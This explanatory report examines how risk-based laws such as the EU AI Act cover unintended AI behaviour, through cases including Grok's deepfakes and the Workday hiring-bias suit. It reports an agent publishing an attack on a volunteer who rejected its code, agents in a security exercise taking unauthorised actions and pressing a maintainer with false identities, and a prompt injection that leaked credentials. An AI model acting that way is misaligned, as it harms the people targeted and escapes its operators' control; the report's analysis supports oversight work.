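# Which unintended behaviours of deployed AI systems are covered by AI risk regulation

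## Unintended behaviour and the tests that decide whether a law applies

Unintended behaviour is anything an AI system does that its developer, deployer or user did not intend. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with tools such as a browser, with little human involvement. In February 2026, an agent running on a program called OpenClaw submitted code to a software project. After the volunteer in charge rejected the code, the agent wrote and published an article attacking that volunteer. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), who report the episode in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, say the agent did this independently.

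Risk-based AI laws give the makers and users of AI duties that depend on the harm their systems could do. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the best known, and California, South Korea and other places have their own. Whether these laws cover an incident depends on facts such as what kind of software was involved, whether anyone had released it and what its makers intended it for, so an AI system's unwanted behaviour is not enough on its own to make them apply.

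### Whose intention

An AI system's behaviour can go against the intentions of the developer who trains the model or builds the system, the deployer who puts it to work (such as an employer using hiring software), or the user who makes the request. These parties often want different things. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. If it orders anyway, it goes against its user's intention but perhaps no one else's, since the developer built it to be able to buy. A chatbot that agrees with everything a distressed user types may be giving that user what they want in the moment, against the intention of the company that trained it. Hiring software that marks down one group of applicants may go against the intentions of both the developer and the employer.

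Rogue behaviour, a narrower and popular term, means that a system acts outside the limits set for it without an operator or attacker telling it to. Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims, or use means, that conflict with what its developer or user wants. Investigators can observe behaviour in logs, but they have to infer misalignment, and Eurasia Review warns against treating an agent's fluent explanation of its own conduct as evidence of it.

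Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose. If a man uses an image generator to turn a photograph of a colleague into a fake nude, the system does what he intended. Misuse can also involve unintended behaviour, because the company that built the generator may never have wanted it to produce such images. A regulator can pursue the company as well as the man.

Attackers can also plant instructions where an agent will read them, a technique called prompt injection. In one incident that Gardhouse and Oueslati describe, an attacker hid commands in a webpage. An agent browsing the page for its user followed the commands and sent the user's login credentials to an outside server, which the attacker intended but the user did not.

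Unintended behaviour also differs from ordinary error, as when a chatbot tries to give a museum's opening hours and gets them wrong. This distinction is the least clear of all. Hiring software that misjudges one applicant has made an error, but if it misjudges applicants of one sex month after month, it is doing something its makers and buyers never asked for.

### The American definition of a control incident

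On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a document that includes a definition covering some unintended AI behaviour and sets out ten voluntary practices. It calls AI "super intelligence" or "SI" throughout because that is the Trump administration's name for it, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

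*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these limits, explicitly or implicitly, to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. If an agent obeys a planted instruction, or if someone has built a hidden trigger into the model, the agencies treat the action as instructed and not as the primary cause of a control incident.

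The agencies also define a control near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

The agencies also distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being directed to. But a control incident need not harm anyone outside the operator's organisation, and it need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised messages to outsiders and the unauthorised movement of physical machinery.

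NIST's *AI Incident Response* proposes another way to sort AI incidents, with one category for attacks on AI and a second for "misuse or malfunction". The second covers both the man with the image generator and the agent that exceeds its task. This division suits a response team that wants to know whether the AI was attacked or caused the incident. A lawmaker deciding whom to hold responsible has more need to know whether a person gave the instruction, and the October definition depends on that.

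The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and added that they "may also apply" to deployers. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying it had particularly in mind agents that are not yet deployed and have reduced safeguards. The definition covers incidents during "use", but most of the advice around it concerns AI in the laboratory.

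A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects to this in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. By his account, about half of the incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party, and none of those outside organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also argues that the definition has a blind spot because it treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, and so excludes them. His firm has an interest in selling protection to potential victims, but the document's own wording supports his point about its audience. His point about prompt injection is weaker, because ordinary cybersecurity rules already deal with attackers and the agencies were trying to isolate cases with no attacker.

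The definition of a control incident is also much narrower than unintended behaviour. Biased hiring software that does nothing beyond ranking applicants stays within the limits of its task, so it causes no control incident, however many people it wrongs. The practices are also not legally binding. Within weeks of their publication, however, National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicted that they would become a benchmark for reasonable care and that the two definitions would appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

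### The case against "rogue", and for it

The press prefers the shorter word "rogue". Townsend's (2026) report on the agencies' document is headlined *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), Bernard Montel, a field chief technology officer at the security company Tenable, argues that a model has no malice or free will. It pursues the objective people set for it, and when it surprises them, it has usually taken a shortcut its developers failed to foresee. He argues that describing this as rebellion gives companies a scapegoat and distracts them from dull but effective measures, such as restricting what an agent can reach. It also distracts regulators from holding companies accountable for flawed software. The article adds that the companies themselves have used the label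 “rogue” for models that were, in almost every case, undergoing tests designed to push them to their limits.

Much of this is persuasive, but Montel's own explanation includes a path that the developers did not anticipate, and people need a word for that. An investigator who assumes there was an intruder will look for a stolen password and find none. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, instead uses "loss of control" for situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This term usefully places the failure with the overseers, but it fits catastrophes better than minor incidents such as an unwanted blog post.

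Calling an AI system "rogue" does not settle who is to blame for what it did, just as calling a lorry "runaway" does not clear the haulier. A stronger objection to the word may be that it is used too loosely. Eurasia Review observes that talk of AI "gone rogue" conflates a criminal directing a tool, an agent exceeding its task and a model giving a wrong answer. The word works if it is limited to behaviour that neither an operator nor an attacker instructed. Either way, it does not change legal duties, which fall on companies and people.

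Montel divides liability for damage between the developer, who answers for the model's basic safety and guardrails, and the business that deploys the agent, which answers for the permissions and access it grants. European regulation makes a similar distinction between the provider, who develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses a system under its own authority. But it gives them duties to fulfil before anything goes wrong.

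### The AI Act's groups and their dates

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sorts AI by risk. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission describes four categories of system: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. Systems in the last category carry no obligations, and the Commission estimated when preparing its proposal that they would make up 85% of all systems. The Act sets duties for the other three categories and, under separate rules, for general-purpose models.

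Article 5 prohibits practices including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. It also prohibits systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans apply to every system, regardless of when its provider released it.

High-risk systems are legal but subject to the strictest duties. A system can qualify as high-risk under Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, or Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Before release, the provider must set up risk management, logging, data governance and human oversight, register the system in an EU database, and write instructions for deployers.

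The transparency duties in Article 50 are lighter. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and deployers must disclose deepfakes.

General-purpose AI models are large models that can be used for many tasks, and companies build chatbots and agents on them. The Act gives their providers separate duties. Article 55 adds further duties for providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

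The EU changed the AI Act's timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. The regulation was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect three days later. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the amendments. The European Parliament's summary of the text it adopted gives the same two dates for high-risk systems. The earlier dates, and the deadline for older general-purpose models, come from the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF).

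| Group | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025; new bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025; for models on the market before that day, 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026; for the marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market by then, 2 December 2026 |
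| High-risk systems, listed uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems, regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

Authorities could not enforce the rules on prohibitions, transparency and general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so those on general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them.

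Parliament delayed the high-risk duties so that technical standards and other support could be in place first. As a result, the Act's strictest duties have not started as of December 2026. For example, the provider of a hiring system listed in Annex III does not yet have any high-risk obligations. Some systems will not be covered even when the duties start, because the Commission says that the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market at that date only if someone significantly modifies it, with a separate deadline for systems that public authorities use.

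### Five tests

Whether a law covers a given incident comes down to five questions:

1. Is the thing a system or a model?
2. Has anyone placed it on the market?
3. Does the law list its use or its capability?
4. Does the law list the harm?
5. Who must then do what?

Under the AI Act, a model is a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The Act has no category for agents, but the Commission reasons that the rules for both models and systems apply to them, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface. The two sets of rules often bind different companies, one that trained the model and one that built a product around it.

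Many of the Act's duties start when a system or model is placed on the market, which means first made available in the EU. A law that starts then can entirely miss behaviour outside ordinary deployment, even when it affects real people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents took unauthorised action against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That is at least as bad as what the OpenClaw agent did to its volunteer. But these agents were not ordinary deployed products, and the institute had deliberately switched off some safeguards and given them internet access. The investigators found no resulting harm.

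The third question has different answers for systems and models. For a system, the answer depends mostly on its use. The list includes sorting job applications but not writing software. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still a draft in July 2026. For a model, the answer depends on capability. The Act presumes that models above a set threshold have high-impact capabilities and so pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and its ability to use tools. California's SB 53 also bases its test on the model, using a threshold of computing power.

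Reporting duties depend mostly on whether an incident caused a listed kind of harm. The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. This definition excludes near misses, but the American agencies invite companies to report them voluntarily.

The last question is easy to overlook but often decisive, because a law can cover a system without requiring anything useful of the one party who could have prevented the harm.

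The agent that attacked the volunteer was a system built on a general-purpose model, which this example assumes was on sale in Europe. The agent was not high-risk, because contributing code to a volunteer project is not an Annex III use, and the high-risk duties had not started anyway. The transparency rules were still six months from taking effect. The ban on harmful manipulation did apply, but it doesn't fit a hostile article well. Damage to a reputation is not named among the four harms, though a lawyer might argue that it falls under fundamental rights. If the model posed systemic risk, its provider still had to assess and reduce the dangers of using it in agents, but may not have heard of this particular agent until the article appeared. Whoever was running the agent owed almost nothing under the Act, though defamation law might apply.

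### Intended purpose

The agent in this example falls outside the high-risk group because of its intended purpose, meaning the use that its provider has in mind and sets out in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Much of the Act depends on this idea, and the 2026 amendments use it too. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that a part of a product now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. An AI system also counts if its failure could endanger health and safety, so intended purpose is not the only test.

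Judging a system by its intended purpose works well for software that reads X-rays. The provider knows what the software is for and tests it on X-rays, and a regulator can compare the tests with the purpose. This comparison is much harder for a general agent, which might compare flight prices, rewrite a database and sort job applications in one afternoon. The provider's documents may describe it only as an assistant.

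Gardhouse and Oueslati, of the policy organisation The Future Society, conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. High-risk systems must be accurate, but accuracy has to be measured against a correct answer, and an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention has no single correct output. The data rules assume a finite set of data that is complete before release, but an agent gathers new data as it works. It does so across settings that its user would normally keep apart, so there is no one "original purpose" against which to judge later processing. Article 14 requires a way to stop the system, but stopping an agent does not cancel the orders it has already placed.

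The objections about accuracy and data apply particularly to open-ended agents, but the difficulty of undoing an agent's actions doesn't depend on whether its purpose is open-ended. An agent built only to trade shares has a clear purpose, and its trades are just as hard to undo.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it can apply in other ways. The Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover agents. The rules on models do not depend on one intended use, and providers of systemic-risk models must include autonomous capabilities and use in agents in their risk management. The voluntary Code of Practice, which these providers can use to show that they comply, addresses both. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other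 systems. A business that adapts a general-purpose system to a listed use, such as screening applicants, can itself become the provider of a high-risk system. Mondaq reports that, under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then cooperate with the new one and disclose known limitations and failure modes.

The EU AI Act only partly covers unintended behaviour by AI agents. Foreseeable misuse is mainly about people using a system wrongly, so it does not obviously include an agent that oversteps while its user does everything right. Providers must also manage foreseeable risks in normal use, but only for high-risk systems. The duties on models reach further but are vague about agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office to clarify what a developer must foresee about the agents that others will build on its model, what counts as adequate protection against loss of control, and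 who is responsible when harm arises only from several agents interacting. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. An agent with no listed high-risk use, running on a model below the systemic-risk threshold, can delete files, publish articles or spend money, yet little in the Act applies to it beyond transparency rules and the basic duties on the model's provider.

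## Grok's sexual deepfakes

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and at the turn of 2026 also owned the social network X. Grok has a public account there. Users can ask it a question or have it alter a picture, and it posts the result for everyone to see. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X gave its users a feature for altering photographs of real people. Many used it to undress women and children, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Demand exploded on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

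### Counting the images

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The newspaper analysed 525,000 of them with two AI models. One identified images containing women, the other classified images as sexual or not, and reviewers checked a selection by hand. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

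The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which scales up to about three million of the full 4.6 million. Much of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from differences in which images were counted. The campaign group included images of men and children, and it treated underwear or swimwear as enough to make an image sexualised.

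The estimate for children is less certain. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but that number is a central estimate and covers all sexualised images of children, whether or not they were illegal. Some surely were, but an image of a child in swimwear could meet the group's definition without meeting a criminal one.

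A third count, in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal attire in 53% of about 20,000 images, and most of those people were women. None of these percentages shows how many of the people were real or had agreed to be pictured. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that Grok made three million sexual deepfakes of real people, though nobody disputes that it made a great many.

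On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. About a week later it announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then produced few bikini images on request but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

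### Whether anyone intended it

Users got the images they asked for, so on their part this was misuse. X also treated it as misuse, and a spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone uploading it. The company declared zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity, so at least officially, it did not want Grok to produce these images.

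*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in early January Grok's account posted "we've identified lapses in safeguards". Grok generates the text on that account, so the post is poor evidence of what xAI knew or wanted, although many readers took it as an admission by the company.

The evidence about xAI's choices is better. The company added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content to Grok in August 2025. Citing internal documents, Vergnolle reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of that year, and concludes that xAI either removed the guardrails or never built them. She also cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. The suspicion is unproven, but Musk did advertise the feature with his own picture.

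On this evidence, the episode was misuse that xAI made very easy. Grok was doing roughly what xAI had built it to do, which was to edit a photograph as instructed. That is true whether xAI wanted the images or just didn't care, though the difference matters for blame.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

An earlier episode comes much closer to unintended behaviour. On 8 July 2025 Grok's account praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. Some users were goading it, but it produced antisemitic remarks even when users hadn't asked for them.

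In an apology four days later, xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the language model. The company said this code had given Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours. Grok was instructed to speak bluntly without fear of offending the politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. When the surrounding posts were extremist, Grok echoed them. xAI removed the code. Musk had offered a slightly different explanation, that Grok was too eager to please and too easy to manipulate.

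Both explanations come from xAI and are convenient for it, since outdated code is less embarrassing than a badly trained model. But the mechanism is plausible. Someone at xAI wrote those instructions to make the chatbot blunt and engaging, and the instructions led to behaviour that xAI says it did not want.

The AI Act barely applied to these posts. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, more than three weeks after the posts appeared, and none of its prohibitions concerns hate speech. The remaining option was the EU's law on online platforms, to the extent that the posts were illegal in a member state. The AI Act therefore covered the posts less than it now covers the sexual images, even though the posts better fit the idea of unintended behaviour.

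### The laws already in force

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already applied to X when the sexual images appeared. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). A platform that fails to assess the risk or does too little to reduce it can breach this duty even if it did not want any of the content.

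The Commission opened its case on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok's functions on its platform in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At the same time, it widened its December 2023 investigation to cover X's recommender systems. The Commission had not decided the Grok case by 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle called the case a stress test for the whole Digital Services Act.

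Vergnolle's study suggests that X is most exposed over its risk reports. X had published three annual reports, and none of them mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and found that Grok comes in three variants, each of them either part of X's service or a related system that X should have assessed. X might answer that Grok is a separate service from another company. If the Commission accepts that argument, a platform could keep a risky AI feature out of its reports by treating it as someone else's product.

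Britain's Online Safety Act also applied. It requires platforms to take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, and to remove such content swiftly once they know of it. The communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January into the company that provides X. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it can fine a company that breaches the Act up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

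But the Act regulates services, and xAI's part in the affair mostly fell outside it. On 3 February Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. A chatbot comes under the Act only if it lets users interact with each other, provides search or produces pornographic material, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X* adds that the rules are based on content that users post, and it is unclear how they apply when X's own software makes it.

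Ofcom tested X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the related reporting and complaints duties, dropping the duties specific to children for now without making any finding on them. It had found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography in certain circumstances, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it. The rest of the case remains open, and Ofcom has not issued a provisional notice of contravention. It promised another update before the end of the year.

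In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including convincing AI forgeries. This ban was in force in January 2026. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but this requirement, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, took effect only on 19 May 2026, more than four months after Grok's images spread. Both provisions cover only images that show nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so a bikini picture generally falls outside them. The criminal provision is also hard to apply to Grok, because the user asked for the image and Grok's account published it.

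In January, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into non-consensual sexual material on X that users had produced with Grok. The California Department of Justice mentioned the case in a later press release about OpenAI but gave no outcome. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, also opened an inquiry. TechSpot also lists France, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil among the countries investigating in January. Private claimants have also gone to court. Vergnolle cites claims that xAI failed to use standard guardrails and accusations that it trained Grok on abuse material.

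### Labels

The AI Act has from the start defined a "deep fake" as image, audio or video content, generated or manipulated by AI, that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear to someone to be authentic. Article 50 requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and deployers who produce deepfakes to disclose that AI made them. China, South Korea and India also have labelling rules.

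Neither of the Article 50 duties applied in January 2026. They took effect on 2 August that year (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

Labels would have done little to help the women on X. The images appeared under the name of an AI chatbot, often right below the request, so many viewers knew they were fake. On a strict reading, some were not deepfakes, since nobody would have taken them for authentic. One woman who found an altered picture of herself demanded that the poster delete it immediately, and a "made with AI" label would not have resolved her complaint.

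### The European ban

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material. "Realistic" means that the face, voice or body is credible, however absurd the setting, so the image need not fool anyone.

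A provider breaks the ban by releasing a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. That covers the specialised undressing apps. But a provider can also break it with a general image generator, if three things are true:

- The design, training or features of the system make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
- Users can get the output without significant technical modification.
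- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

This second route does not depend on what the provider intended. Intended purpose decides much elsewhere in the Act, but here it is only one of two grounds for the ban. For this reason, the law firm Taylor Wessing, quoted in 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), a Hungarian news report, expects that the ban may reach everyday image generators. The preamble gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Under the preamble, providers should also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around these safeguards.

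Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, and the preamble expressly excludes accidental generation. The Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out anyone using AI in a personal, non-professional activity. So a man who uses AI at home to undress his neighbour in a photograph is probably not covered by the ban, and a prosecutor would have to find an offence in national criminal law.

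If the ban had applied in early January, Grok would probably have failed the second test for any image that showed intimate parts, because a one-line request was enough and huge numbers of users were making such requests. But much of what caused the outrage would have been lawful, because the preamble excludes partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Most bikini pictures fall under this exclusion. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, lists a fake image of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini among those that led to the ban. The ban as adopted does not seem to cover that image.

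The wording is narrow because a ban on images of people in revealing clothes would also cover software for trying on swimwear, and because the legislators had to justify a limit on free expression. But the narrow wording makes the estimate of three million a very poor guide to how many prohibited images Grok made.

Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, the Commission used its DSA powers to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps. Its draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

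National enforcement has started badly. The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible that day, UA.News reports. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities meant to police the Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. Research cited by 444 found 181 undressing sites, with more than 40 million unique visitors a month on average.

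The Commission will supervise Grok on X, because the Omnibus puts it in charge of AI systems embedded in very large platforms. The Omnibus also makes the platform's DSA risk assessment the "first point of entry" for examining such a system, and X's risk assessment reports never mentioned Grok. The AI Office can still investigate on its own, but the AI Act and the DSA now depend on each other.

Even people who wanted action against such images have doubts about the ban. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, argues that legislators rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure, since the Act already had a process for reviewing its list of prohibitions. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new provision when it had not yet enforced the DSA. She has a point about the platform X, but the ban can also reach small undressing sites, which the DSA risk duties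 at issue here do not cover because the sites are not very large platforms.

### What rules about content leave out

These laws apply to a type of content. Once a system produces an intimate image of a real person, or a platform spreads it, the provider and the platform have duties, whether or not anyone intended it to happen. This makes the laws unusually easy to apply to unintended output, because a regulator can examine the images and the safeguards without having to work out the model's goal.

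These provisions are limited by their focus on particular kinds of images and text. They would not have applied if Grok had deleted its users' photographs without being asked, because that would have produced neither. The agent that published an attack on a volunteer did produce text, but not of a listed kind. The DSA covers somewhat more than the others, because its systemic risks include disinformation and addictive design, but it too is about what platforms do to the people who use them. The Omnibus describes "unpredictable model behaviour" as one of the risks that the AI Act's high-risk requirements address, but it postponed those requirements.

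Deepfakes may still be poorly covered. Ntow, a master's student at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Deepfake Blindspot in AI Governance* (2025), a year before the ban, that lawmakers concentrate on elections and intimate images and neglect fraud. Her examples include a fabricated video of a real doctor giving false medical advice, and a Hong Kong scam in which fraudsters impersonated executives and took $25 million from the engineering company Arup. The AI Act requires a label in such cases, but fraudsters will not add one. Ntow wants deepfakes used for fraud, impersonation or large-scale misinformation to count as high-risk, with compulsory controls and audits.

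The new ban addresses her objection only for sexual images, so most of the objection stands. Her remedy is difficult to apply, though, because the high-risk list depends largely on a system's intended use, and no provider of a voice generator will state that its product is for defrauding companies. The second route in the new ban would suit voice cloning better, because it depends on what a provider could foresee and what it did to prevent it. So far the EU has used that route only for intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

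## Biased hiring software

Biased hiring software should be an easy case for risk-based law, because the AI Act lists hiring as a high-risk use and companies openly sell the software for that purpose. However, the leading dispute about it is American and rests on discrimination statutes decades older than the software.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has a finance degree and suffers from anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that collect and screen applications through Workday, a maker of human-resources software. He says he was rejected every time. One rejection came within an hour of his applying at 12:55 a.m. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job that he says matched the contract work he was already doing there. These allegations appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's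 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), and he has not yet had to prove them.

In 2023 Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. He alleges that its tools learned from biased data and reflect employers' biases, and that its personality tests tend to screen out people with depression. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday denies the claims. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* said that the tools do not make hiring decisions and look only at qualifications. If so, Workday did not intend any bias in them, and presumably neither did its customers.

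Mobley does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Since the Supreme Court decided Griggs v. Duke Power in 1971, American law has recognised claims of disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice falls much harder on a protected group. Duke Power required a diploma and aptitude tests for promotion, which kept most of its Black employees out of better jobs. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article in the University of Miami Law Review, explains that the claimant must first identify a specific practice with a statistically significant effect on the group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative was available.

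It was harder to establish that a software vendor could be liable at all. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an "employment agency", according to the law firm Proskauer. Mobley then argued that Workday was the employers' agent. On 12 July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this as plausible, since the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" and the employers had allegedly given Workday their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. Lin asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out every graduate of a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does so. Those employers would not intend to discriminate, so unless the law covered the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.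 Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination, but the case continued on disparate impact.

The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (16 May 2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. More than 15,000 joined. Workday argued that the age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a view that two federal appeals courts share. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, as HR Dive reports, and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). A higher court could still agree with Workday and end the age claim.

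Her ruling of 22 June 2026 also let claims under California law proceed, wherever the applicants live, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of medical leave as a stand-in for disability (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

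### Measuring the gap

Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and screening software passes 30 from the first group and 48 from the second. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.48, a ratio of 0.625. Under the four-fifths guideline used in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of adverse impact. The software would have had to pass at least 39 people from the first group to meet the guideline.

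The plaintiffs in Mobley use another measure, standard deviations. On 15 September 2026 they asked the court to certify nationwide classes (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). In their motion, they put the disparity in rejections at more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris.

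The number of standard deviations measures how unlikely a gap is to be due to chance, and for a gap of a given size it grows with the number of applicants. The gap in the example above is about 2.6 standard deviations. With a million applicants in each group and the same overall pass rate, a gap of 18 standard deviations would be only about 1.2 percentage points, a ratio of pass rates of roughly 0.97. If the plaintiffs' numbers are correct, chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the numbers alone do not establish that the gap is large or that the software caused it.

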